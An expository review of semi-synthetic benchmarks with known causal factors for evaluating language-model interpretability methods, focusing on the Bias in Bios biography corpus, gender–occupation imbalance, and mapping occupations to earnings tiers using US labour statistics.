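# Semi-synthetic benchmarks with known causal factors for testing interpretability methods on language models

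## Why interpretability methods need data with known causes

Researchers use interpretability methods to try to work out why a language model gives the answers it gives. With an ordinary language model, nobody can check whether a method has found the right causes, because those causes are unknown. A semi-synthetic benchmark provides test data whose causes are known. Its builder takes real texts, assigns each one a few causal factors (such as the gender and occupation of the person it describes), and computes a label from those factors by a written rule. The builder therefore knows what causes the label and can check whether a method finds those causes.

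A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a series of layers that recompute them. The numbers computed inside the model are called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 per token at the output of each of its 26 layers. Anyone with a copy of a model can read its activations, but they are not labeled with what they represent. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compares the difficulty of decoding them to that of decoding brain activity.

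### Factors and entanglement

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding the concepts behind a model's behaviour without labels for those concepts. It explains the problem using a hypothetical prompt that contains a short biography and a question about whether the person earns six figures. Suppose the model gives "yes" a high probability for lawyers and doctors and a low one for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, whose pay lies in between, the probability is higher when the biography describes a man. Two factors then drive the answer, gender and earnings tier (high, medium or low), and they produce four behaviour classes: high earners, medium-earning men, medium-earning women, and low earners.

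Someone checking the model for bias would like to read those two factors off its activations, but activations usually entangle them. In a toy example, a model stores two activations, $a_1 = t + g$ and $a_2 = t - g$, where the tier $t$ is 0, 1 or 2 and gender $g$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Changing either factor changes both activations, and $a_1 = 1$ fits both a female accountant and a male painter. The two activations together still determine both factors, since $t = (a_1 + a_2)/2$ and $g = (a_1 - a_2)/2$. The pair $(t, g)$ is a disentangled representation, meaning that each dimension follows only one factor. Recovering it is easy with two activations and a known encoding, but it is a research problem with thousands of activations and an unknown encoding.

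Real models probably make the problem worse by representing more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Researchers disagree about how extensive this mixing is. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most single neurons have one main meaning. He put the share at about 70% in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't show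 whether the model's answer depends on that neuron.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool is a probe. A researcher collects biographies with known gender labels, records the model's activations, and trains a small classifier to predict gender from them. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about gender, but the model may not use it. A model trained to continue text is likely to track "he" and "she", whether or not they affect its answer to a question about salary. *From Correlation to Cause* lists among the toolkit's known failures that a probe can pick up correlations the network never uses. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a probe is highly accurate, yet pushing the activations along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. Probes also need labels, so they find only features that someone has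 annotated.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without labels. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

The $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the learned directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and the $z_j$ are the features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Standard training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the $z_j$, which encourages the network to use few features at a time, in the hope that each will match one concept. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means and which ones affect the answer, and the dictionary may split a single concept across several features. Goyal and colleagues give the example of "Einstein" being represented as a combination of "scientist",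 "Germany" and "famous person". Each of these features is readable, but an experimenter who wants to change the "Einstein" concept has to change all three.

### Why a real model cannot settle the matter

Suppose an SAE trained on the salary model yields a feature that looks like "man in a mid-paid job". Researchers would need the true list of factors to tell whether the model uses this feature in its computation or the SAE created it by blending several factors. No such list exists for a real model, so researchers have relied on indirect scores, such as how well the SAE reconstructs the activations or how easily another model can describe its features.

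Those scores are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has discovered real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real activations but kept key parts fixed at, or close to, random values, which should have prevented them from discovering real features. These SAEs still scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a few features suffice to predict a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour.

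The same team also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known, randomly drawn directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Knowing the true directions made it possible to measure a difference that explained variance did not reflect. One design had recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three had recovered only 7–9%, almost all from among the most frequent.

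### Structural causal models

The true answer to the salary question can be written as a structural causal model, a standard form in causal inference. This is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes. In a diagram of the model, each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the salary case, arrows run from gender and earnings tier to the behaviour class.

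Such a model distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) uses smoking and life expectancy as its example. Occupation may influence both, which makes it a confounder, so comparing smokers with non-smokers mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of occupation. An intervention, written $do(T = t)$, sets the variable $T$ to the value $t$ and removes every arrow that leads into $T$. In general, $P(Y \mid do(T = t))$ differs from $P(Y \mid T = t)$. Biographies have the same problem. If women in the collection have low-paid jobs more often than men, a language model could answer "yes" less often for women without using gender at all.

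Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. A probe gives evidence of association. Editing activations and watching the output gives evidence about interventions, for the prompts the researcher tried. A claim about what would have happened in a single case is counterfactual and needs stronger evidence than either. An example is the claim that this accountant would have got a "yes" if the biography had described a man. Joshi and colleagues find that papers often make claims on a higher rung than their evidence supports. *LIBERTy* (2026), which presents a benchmark for explanations of language models, argues that reliable tests are lacking because the true mechanism is out of reach in practice. Benchmark builders who write the structural causal model first know the mechanism from the start.

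### Identifiability, and the infinity of solutions

More data does not make up for not knowing the true causes, for a mathematical reason that concerns identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. The usual aim for learned factors is slightly looser. A method should recover the true factors up to reordering and rescaling, since their order and units hardly matter.

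Take two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, both following the standard bell curve, and suppose some unknown process turns them into data. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A process that starts from them, undoes the mixing and then continues as before produces exactly the same data. A method given only the data therefore cannot distinguish the $z$'s from the $u$'s, even though each $u$ is a blend of both $z$'s. This mixing is a rotation by 45 degrees with one axis flipped. Other angles also work, so there are infinitely many solutions.

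Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove more generally that for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many fully entangled alternatives fit the observations equally well. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the good models without access to the true factors.

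The theorem is about arbitrary data, and it is less clear how far it applies in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that favours the right solution. Methods exploit this structure by adding assumptions. SAEs assume that few features are active at once. Goyal and colleagues assume that changing a single factor is enough to move some examples from one behaviour class to another, and prove that under this and one further assumption their method recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling. Such a guarantee applies only if the assumptions hold, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify this on a real model. Test data designed to satisfy the assumptions can at least show whether the method recovers the factors as the proof predicts.

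### Three kinds of test data

Goyal and colleagues test their method on three kinds of data, which differ in how much the experimenter controls and how much comes from the real world.

| Kind of data | Input | What produces the label | Are the causes known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Numbers or sentences generated from chosen factors | A written rule | Yes |
| Semi-synthetic | Real text, such as online biographies | A written rule applied to factors of the text | Yes |
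| Natural | Real prompts | The language model's own output | No |

Fully synthetic data give the most control, because the builder decides how many factors there are, how they correlate and how they mix. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. As with real concepts, some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a parent feature is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. None of the SAE designs they tried was perfect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to test the evaluation scores themselves, by checking whether popular scores rise and fall with an SAE's true quality,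 which can't be computed for a real model.

Passing a test on data with known causes is much weaker evidence than failing one, because the builder included only the difficulties they thought of. Keith and colleagues make this complaint about synthetic data in causal inference, which they say contains no "unknown unknowns" and leaves the researcher many free choices.

Semi-synthetic data address part of the complaint. A real language model reads a real biography, and the method has to separate two factors from everything else the activations carry, such as the person's university, the city and the tone of the text. But the builder has less control, because the texts limit which factors and combinations are available. If few of the biographies describe female surgeons, for example, the builder cannot simply add more. Researchers also still choose which properties to use, and Keith and colleagues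 warn that they may unintentionally pick the ones they know their method will recover. Keith and colleagues suggest a competition in which one group builds the data and other groups run their methods without seeing how they were built. The label also still comes from the rule rather than the language model, so a good score is mainly evidence about the method and only indirectly about the model.

Natural data are realistic, but their causal factors are unknown. For their natural-data case, Goyal and colleagues studied when Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, refuses a request. They used harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful, and reduced the model's activations to two dimensions. From the resulting plot, they interpreted one dimension as harmfulness and the other as topic. This interpretation is plausible, but there are no known causal factors to check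 it against.

### Where the idea came from

Semi-synthetic text data started in causal inference. In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) studied whether including a theorem helps a computer-science paper get accepted, and whether a gender label changes the popularity of a Reddit comment. Nobody can observe the same paper both with and without its theorem, so there is no known true effect to compare an estimate with. They therefore kept the real texts and their real properties and simulated only the outcome, using a formula that included a known effect. For the Reddit comments, they set the true effect to 1.00. A naive comparison gave 1.24, and their best method gave 1.07 or 1.15, depending on the final estimation step.

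Other papers choose different parts of the data to invent. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) takes diagnoses, demographic data and clinical notes from real hospital records and specifies the remaining relationships by hand. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) also uses a language generator to write the texts, so that a known effect on the text itself can be built in.

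The practice of scoring a method by the factors it recovers comes from research on images. Since the 2010s that field has had datasets of simple pictures in which the experimenter sets shape, colour and position. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, found no equivalent for text and made two datasets. Every sentence in the first says that a person had a job in a city in a given year, and the four factors are the year, name, occupation and city. Three sentence templates, filled with 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities, yield 720,000 sentences. The second dataset combines parts of speech under simple grammatical rules, without regard to meaning, and uses at most five words for each part of speech. A factor such as "adjective" may be missing from a sentence, whereas a shape in the image datasets always has a colour.

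Zhang and colleagues then tried methods that had worked on images. Results varied much more between repeated runs of the same method than between methods, and the six scores they used often disagreed. They also built strings from four letters, each letter a factor with 20 possible values, and moved step by step from one string's representation to another's. With an ideal representation, all four letters change along the way. With the best learned representations, only the first letter changed, or in one case the first two. Since the methods struggled with four-letter strings, they would have more difficulty with ordinary prose.

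The biography-and-earnings benchmark of Goyal and colleagues combines the two lines of work. Dhanya Sridhar co-wrote both that paper and the 2019 one on theorems and Reddit comments, and both pair real text with a computed outcome. The benchmark's scores, MCC and DCI, come from the work on disentanglement.

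## Choosing a text corpus and the factors it carries

To build a semi-synthetic benchmark, researchers first choose a corpus (a large collection of texts) and a few factors that vary across it. The texts have to reveal those factors. If a biography gives no clue to the person's occupation, a language model that reads it has no information about occupation to encode, so an interpretability method that finds none has not failed.

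The factor labels must also come from a source other than the model or method under test. Suppose a researcher asked Llama-3.1-8B to guess each person's occupation, then used those guesses to score a method that reads Llama's activations. The method could score well by reproducing Llama's mistakes.

Finally, every combination of factor values has to occur often enough to measure. If all the nurses in a corpus were women and all the surgeons were men, a feature that follows gender and a feature that follows occupation would take matching values on every text, and we could not use any score to distinguish them. Real text may not contain every combination, but the template sentences of Zhang and colleagues do, because they pair every name with every job, city and year.

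### How the biographies were collected

Goyal and colleagues took their texts from a corpus that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether programs that guess people's occupations from online biographies treat men and women differently. Their raw material was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and they extracted the biographies in four steps:

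1. They searched for lines that begin with two capitalised words, as a name does, followed by "is a(n) (xxx) title". The title is an occupation from the US government's standard list, and "xxx" leaves room for a modifier such as "registered".
2. They found the 28 most frequent occupations in a small part of the archive, merging some titles. "Economics professor", for example, became "professor".
3. They collected biographies for those 28 occupations from sixteen crawls made between 2014 and 2018.
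4. They removed duplicates, which they defined as biographies with the same first name, last name and occupation, and no conflict between middle names.

The remaining 397,340 biographies range from 18 to 194 tokens, with a median of 72. The paper's invented example begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" and goes on to say where she studied and what she has worked on. The occupation label comes from the opening sentence and the gender label from the pronoun "she".

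Both labels come from string matching, so they don't depend on the language model being tested. They are rough, though. Someone who is both a poet and a professor gets only one occupation, and the method finds only people with biographies on the web. The 28 occupations include yoga teacher, DJ and chiropractor but not driver, cleaner or shop assistant, so a "low earnings" group made by sorting them by pay would leave out those low-paid jobs.

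Several versions of the corpus exist. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) uses one with 393,423 biographies, while LabHC's *Bias in Bios* on Hugging Face has 396,189. This difference of about 1% is unlikely to change any conclusion, but anyone reproducing a benchmark exactly needs to know which version it used.

Goyal and colleagues sampled 20,000 biographies and split them into 14,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. They kept the corpus's gender labels and replaced the 28 occupations with three earnings tiers.

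### Rare occupations and rarer combinations

The corpus has 118,400 professors (29.8% of the total) and 1,406 rappers (0.35%). A random sample of 20,000 would contain about 5,960 professors and 71 rappers, and a test set of 3,000 about 11 rappers.

Dividing each occupation by gender produces much smaller groups. The table uses counts from Eshuijs and colleagues for four of the most lopsided occupations. For comparison, it includes official US workforce figures for 2023, reprinted in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a study of how language models respond to names in hiring.

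| Occupation | Women | Men | Women's share in the corpus | Women's share in the US workforce | Rarer gender in a sample of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 92.7% | 86.3% | about 15 men |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 90.9% | 87.4% | about 88 men |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 14.9% | 20.0% | about 100 women |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 9.7% | – | about 7 women |

For the three occupations with official figures, the corpus is more lopsided than the workforce. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people with online biographies differ from workers in general. They didn't expect this to undermine their findings about bias, but the imbalance matters more for a benchmark, because it determines how many examples each combination of factors has.

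Grouping occupations into earnings tiers makes the smallest categories much larger. With 28 occupations and two genders there are 56 combinations, one of which contains only seven women rappers. With three tiers there are only six combinations. But the texts within a tier can still differ widely. Whichever tier includes professors gets about 6,000 biographies full of references to universities and publications, so a learned dimension that follows academic vocabulary could be partly mistaken for one that follows earnings.

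### How strongly gender depends on occupation

Two factors are statistically dependent if knowing one helps to predict the other. A simple way to measure this is to guess each person's gender from their occupation alone, always choosing the more common gender in that occupation. The expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{o} P(o)\,\max\{P(\text{woman}\mid o),\; P(\text{man}\mid o)\}$$

where $o$ runs over the 28 occupations. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis on fairness in language processing, puts this figure at 62%. Men make up 53.9% of LabHC's copy, so someone who ignored occupation and always guessed "man" would be right about 54% of the time. Knowing the occupation adds about eight percentage points.

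That sounds modest for such a lopsided table. The main reason is that professors, who make up almost a third of the corpus, are split fairly evenly between men and women. The dependence is much stronger among some other occupations, so the choice of occupations matters as much as the choice of corpus. In a corpus with only the nurses and surgeons from the table, guessing gender from occupation would be right 88.5% of the time.

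Grouping occupations into earnings tiers can also hide some of the dependence between gender and occupation. Goyal and colleagues put nurses and accountants in the medium tier, the only tier where gender affects the label in their benchmark. Even if that tier had equal numbers of men and women, a large share of the women would be nurses. A learned dimension that separated nurses from everyone else in the tier would then correlate with gender without representing it. Correlated factors also make it harder to score a method.

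### Balancing, reweighting and reporting

The most direct remedy is to discard biographies until the factors are independent. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, distinguish two targets. Under conditional balance, each occupation has equal numbers of men and women, but occupations keep their original frequencies. Under joint balance, every combination of occupation and gender is equally common. In symbols, with 28 occupations and two genders,

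$$\text{conditional: } P(g \mid o) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{joint: } P(o, g) = \tfrac{1}{56}$$

Balancing men and women within each occupation is enough to make gender independent of occupation, and the corpus is large enough to allow it. Only 7.3% of dietitians are men, so a balanced set can keep at most about 14.5% of all dietitians. Keeping the occupations in their original proportions then limits the whole corpus to about 57,000 biographies. This discards most of the data but still leaves almost three times as many biographies as Goyal and colleagues used.

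Balancing gender and occupation jointly discards far more biographies. The corpus has only 136 women rappers, so each combination of gender and occupation can have at most 136 biographies, for a total of 7,616. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this limit in one experiment by dropping every occupation that had fewer than 1,000 training biographies for either gender. They sampled 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of the remaining 21 occupations, for a total of 42,000. This removed seven occupations, some of which a benchmark builder might need to fill an earnings tier.

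A builder can also keep every biography and give the rare ones more weight. For conditional balance, Eshuijs and colleagues use the weight $1/(2P(g \mid o))$, so a female surgeon counts about 3.4 times and a male surgeon about 0.6 times. For joint balance the weight is $1/P(o,g)$, so one female rapper counts about as much as 430 professors. A few unusual biographies can then dominate training. Eshuijs and colleagues' standard classifier predicted occupation with 80.1% accuracy under the conditional weights and 72.1% under the joint weights. For a classifier trained by reinforcement learning, the corresponding accuracies were 79.2% and 45.8%.

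Repeating rare biographies has a similar weakness, because copies add no new text. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) compared all three approaches using BERT, an early language model. The comparison measured how much more often the model recognised an occupation correctly for one gender than for the other. The typical gap was 7.5 percentage points with ordinary training, 6.2 with repeated examples, 5.3 with discarded examples and 4.6 with reweighting. Discarding examples lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, while the other two methods hardly changed it.

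None of these methods eliminated the gap. One likely reason is that men and women in the same occupation may still describe themselves differently, even when the labels are balanced. The language model also learned associations between gender and occupation before it was given the benchmark, and resampling biographies doesn't change its existing activations.

Another option is to study gender within one occupation at a time. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains an SAE on the biographies and, because the corpus is imbalanced, extracts a separate gender direction for each occupation. This removes differences between occupations, but it requires occupation labels and enough men and women in every occupation, so the shortage of women rappers is again a problem.

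The easiest option is to leave the data unchanged and report how strongly the factors are correlated. The correlation remains, but readers can judge whether a method could have mistaken one factor for the other. Goyal and colleagues don't describe a balancing step or report the correlation between gender and earnings tier. A table of counts for the six combinations would take little work to add.

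### The sentence that names the occupation

De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the first sentence of each biography before using a classifier to predict the occupation, because that sentence states it. A benchmark for interpretability methods can keep the sentence, since its factors are supposed to be readable, but doing so changes what the benchmark tests. If the text contains "nurse", a method can do well by finding activations that respond to job titles. Without the sentence, the language model has to infer the occupation from details such as degrees, employers and specialities, and the method has to find the result of that inference.

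Removing the sentence can make the task unfair. Chen and colleagues found that some occupations were hard even for people to identify without it. For those biographies, the label is correct but the text doesn't support it, so a perfect method would still lose points. They instead kept the first sentence and blanked out the occupation wherever it appeared. For example, "Alice is a nurse working at a hospital" loses only the word "nurse". Their classifier did better than the same model trained on the original version, which they attribute to the extra context.

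The corpus supports all of these choices. According to the notes Microsoft published with the code, each record contains the whole biography, the length of its first sentence, and a version without the person's name and obvious gender words. Goyal and colleagues don't say whether their texts include the first sentence, although this affects how hard their benchmark is.

### What remains after the gender words are gone

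A benchmark builder who wants gender to be less obvious can remove the words that state it. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They then tested whether classifiers could still predict gender, using the balanced set of 21 occupations so that occupation could not help. A classifier that saw only which words were present was right 65.5% of the time and a small neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance.

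The neural network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Deleting those words as well would not solve the problem, because many other words correlate weakly with gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may present themselves differently or specialise in different areas of the same occupation.

Stronger language models pick up more of this signal. Jourdan reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, predicted gender with over 90% accuracy after training on biographies without the explicit gender words. Predicting gender from occupation alone gives 62% accuracy, so most of RoBERTa's accuracy must come from other parts of the text.

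Chen and colleagues found the same hidden signal in another way. They trained a simple word-based classifier to predict occupation and set its weights for the explicit gender words to zero, so swapping "he" for "she" could not change its predictions. For most occupations, the classifier still recognised men and women at different rates.

Swapping the words is therefore not the same as changing the person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this distinction about their own swapping test, in which 4.6% to 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. The test shows what a classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words. Testing what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender would also require changing everything else in the biography that depends on gender.

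If gender is a causal factor in a benchmark, it is better to keep the pronouns. Without them, simple classifiers misclassify the gender of about a third of people, so a low score could be due to uninformative text rather than a failure of the method. But keeping them means that gender appears in many places at once. A learned dimension that matches the gender label might respond to pronouns, first names, words such as "husband", or all of them, and the label alone is not enough to tell which.

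### What a pronoun leaves out

The gender label records whether a biography uses "he" or "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues call it "(likely) self-identified" because people usually write their own online biographies in the third person or have someone who knows them do it, though they can't be sure who wrote any given biography. They warn that a binary label misses important aspects of gender and erases people who don't fit it. Non-binary people have no category of their own, and the label does not distinguish transgender from cisgender people. Goyal and colleagues use two genders because the corpus has only two.

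More detailed labels alone would not fix this. *Wikigender* (2022), a study of English Wikipedia biographies, started from data with nine gender categories but left out the seven other than male and female, which together made up less than 1% of the entries. At that rate, a sample of 20,000 would have fewer than 200 such people across seven categories and three earnings tiers, or fewer than ten per combination on average. To include them, a builder would have to search for their biographies deliberately or write new ones, which would make the corpus somewhat less realistic.

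## Attaching external statistics to the text

The biographies have labels for gender and occupation but not for pay. A benchmark builder can add pay as a factor by looking up official earnings for each occupation and attaching the figure to every biography with that label. Goyal and colleagues did this with the US Department of Labor's Employment and Earnings by Occupation data. They used men's median salary in each occupation to split the occupations into low, medium and high earnings tiers, with cutoffs at the 1/3 and 2/3 quantiles.

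To apply the rule, the builder has to choose which year's statistics to use, match each occupation to an official category, decide how to handle blank cells, and decide whether "a third of the way up" means a third of the occupations or a third of the biographies. Any of these choices can move an occupation and all its biographies to another tier.

### Choosing the table, year and population

Goyal and colleagues don't give a year for their data. The web address in their paper leads to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Occupations* page, which lists the table they name and more than a dozen others. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* uses data with the same name and cites the 2022 American Community Survey, an annual household survey by the US Census Bureau. Hal Daumé III co-wrote both papers, so the benchmark probably uses the same survey, though perhaps from a different year.

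The main alternative is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers by detailed occupation*, which uses a different household survey. The two sources can rank occupations differently. In the 2020 weekly table, male professors had a median of $1,633, ahead of architects ($1,549) and accountants ($1,520). In the annual figures for 2022, they ranked below both, at $88,740, compared with $110,070 for architects and $91,014 for accountants. A change in professors' rank could move almost a third of the biographies to another tier.

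The tables also cover different people. According to the notes to the U.S. Department of Labor's *EqualPay infographic*, its annual Census figures include the self-employed and its weekly figures exclude them. The weekly series leaves out even people who have incorporated their business, according to *Employed full time*, a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. Many photographers, dentists and DJs probably work for themselves, and a weekly median for these occupations covers only employees, so the annual table is the better choice for this corpus.

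Medians can also jump from one year to the next. The Institute for Women's Policy Research publishes yearly summaries of the weekly table. Its *Occupational Wage Gap Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) lists a median of $2,320 a week for male financial managers, while its *The Numbers Don’t Add Up* (2026), which covers the following year, lists $2,023. Their pay is unlikely to have fallen by 13% in a year, so part of the change is probably sampling noise. Financial managers are not in the corpus, but they are a large occupation, and medians for smaller ones are likely to be noisier. Averaging several years would reduce this noise.

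The 2025 weekly figures exclude October, when the federal government shutdown stopped the survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics averaged the other eleven months and warns that the results are not strictly comparable with other years. The missing month probably won't reorder many occupations, but a builder who uses 2025 data should mention it.

### Building the crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the corpus's categories to those of the external statistics. Some matches are easy, such as "attorney" to "Lawyers", but others take judgement. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* matches "teacher" to "Secondary school teachers", although the corpus label could apply to a teacher at any kind of school. Elementary and middle school teachers have their own row, and in the 2020 weekly earnings table, men in that row earned about 5% less than male secondary school teachers.

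The same paper found earnings for only 18 of the corpus's 28 occupations. Census Reporter's *Table B24121*, which lists the occupations in the American Community Survey, does have a possible row for each of the other ten, but most of the matches are loose:

| Occupation in the corpus | Nearest official category | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Music directors and composers | Includes music directors |
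| Pastor | Clergy | Includes clergy of every religion |
| Filmmaker | Producers and directors | May include people who work outside film |
| DJ | Disc jockeys, except radio | Radio DJs are in another row, with broadcast announcers |
| Model | Models, demonstrators, and product promoters | Includes people who demonstrate products |
| Yoga teacher | Exercise trainers and group fitness instructors | Same row as personal trainers |
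| Painter | Artists and related workers, or Painters and paperhangers | Depends on whether the person paints pictures or houses |
| Rapper | Musicians and singers | No row for rappers |
| Poet | Writers and authors | No row for poets |
| Comedian | Actors, or a row for other entertainers | No row for comedians |

A rapper would therefore get the median for all musicians and singers, and a poet the median for all writers. The census table covers only people who work full time all year, which probably leaves out many poets.

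Goyal and colleagues put painters in the low tier, so they either found a match for at least one of these ten occupations or used their own judgement. They don't publish their crosswalk or say what they did with the other nine.

Professors, by contrast, are easy to match, but the survey has a single broad category for postsecondary teachers, so a professor of surgery and a community-college instructor get the same figure. The corpus also has only one label for professors, so it can't be used to separate them.

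Other researchers have had similar trouble matching occupations to labour statistics. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, dropped 8 of 40 occupations that they couldn't match. Dropping is the cleanest option, but in the biography corpus it would remove most of the artists and performers. The alternative is to accept broader categories, as Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) did in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They mapped 15 occupations to official categories and matched "scientist" to the whole group of life, physical and social science occupations. They needed only the share of women in each category. Such a broad match would be risky for earnings, because men's median weekly earnings within that group ranged from $1,116 for one category of technicians to $2,103 for medical scientists in the 2020 table.

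Gadhia and colleagues and *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* both print their crosswalks, so readers can check them. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* matches "janitor" to "First-line supervisors of housekeeping and janitorial workers" in its comparison with workforce statistics, although the official lists also have a row for janitors. Women made up 44.1% of the supervisors in 2023, while IWPR puts women's share of full-time janitors at 30.5% in 2025. Janitors aren't in the biography corpus, but a slip like this would be hard to find if the crosswalk were unpublished.

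### Blank cells and pay ceilings

Even a well-matched occupation may have no pay figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women's median earnings 82 percent of men's in 2016* (2017) explains that the agency doesn't publish a median for groups of fewer than 50,000 workers. The 2020 table gives a median for the 295,000 women who worked as paralegals but not for the 48,000 men. The three rows for psychologists have no male median either, since none contains more than 13,000 men. A builder who uses men's pay will therefore be missing figures mostly for occupations in which few men work.

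When a figure is missing, the builder could use the median for men and women together, take a figure from another year or survey, or drop the occupation. Using another source can change an occupation's income tier. In the 2022 annual data, male paralegals had a median of $55,722, which clearly makes them low earners, and women earned 3% more. In the 2025 weekly data, IWPR found that women paralegals earned 61.5% of what men did, or $730 a week less. This implies a male median of about $1,900 a week, the same as for male registered nurses, which would put paralegals with nurses in the medium tier. Much of the difference may be noise because there are so few men in the occupation.

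A cell can also be blank because the figure is too high to report. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* gives no separate medians for male and female physicians or surgeons, and explains that they exceed the survey's reporting ceiling of $250,000. This can't fully explain the missing medians for physicians. Their overall median is $234,274, and an overall median always lies between the male and female medians, so at least one of those must be below the ceiling.

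These blanks do little harm if the builder keeps the affected occupations at the top of the list, because quantiles depend mainly on rank. Deleting the occupations is worse because it can move the cut points. With physicians and surgeons at the top, the 18 matched occupations split into three tiers of six, and psychologists ($106,467) are the best-paid occupation in the medium tier. Deleting physicians and surgeons lowers the upper cut point to $91,442 and moves psychologists to the high tier, although their pay hasn't changed.

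### Setting the cut points

The table below applies the rule to twelve of the occupations, using the 2022 figures from *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*. The last two columns show the tiers under two readings of "quantile". The first reading counts each occupation once, and the second counts each biography, where occupations with more biographies affect the cut points more.

| Occupation | Men's median earnings, 2022 | Tier, counting occupations | Tier, counting biographies |
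|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | $52,014 | Low | Low |
| Paralegal | $55,722 | Low | Low |
| Dietitian | $59,936 | Low | Low |
| Teacher | $66,453 | Low | Low |
| Journalist | $68,568 | Medium | Low |
| Nurse | $84,879 | Medium | Low |
| Professor | $88,740 | Medium | Medium |
| Accountant | $91,014 | Medium | High |
| Software engineer | $129,101 | High | High |
| Attorney | $162,510 | High | High |
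| Dentist | $200,421 | High | High |
| Surgeon | above $250,000 | High | High |

Splitting the occupations evenly by count puts four in each of the three tiers, with cut points between teachers and journalists and between accountants and software engineers.

Counting biographies requires each occupation's share of the sample. For simplicity, suppose that professors make up 29.8% of it, as they do in the full corpus, and that the other eleven occupations have 6.4% each. The five lowest-paid occupations then account for 31.9% of biographies, and adding nurses brings the total to 38.3%. The 1/3 point therefore falls among the nurses, and the lower cut point is their median, $84,879. Adding professors brings the total to 68.1%, so the 2/3 point falls among them and the upper cut point is $88,740. If an occupation at a cut point goes in the tier below it, nurses are in the low tier and professors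 are in the medium tier.

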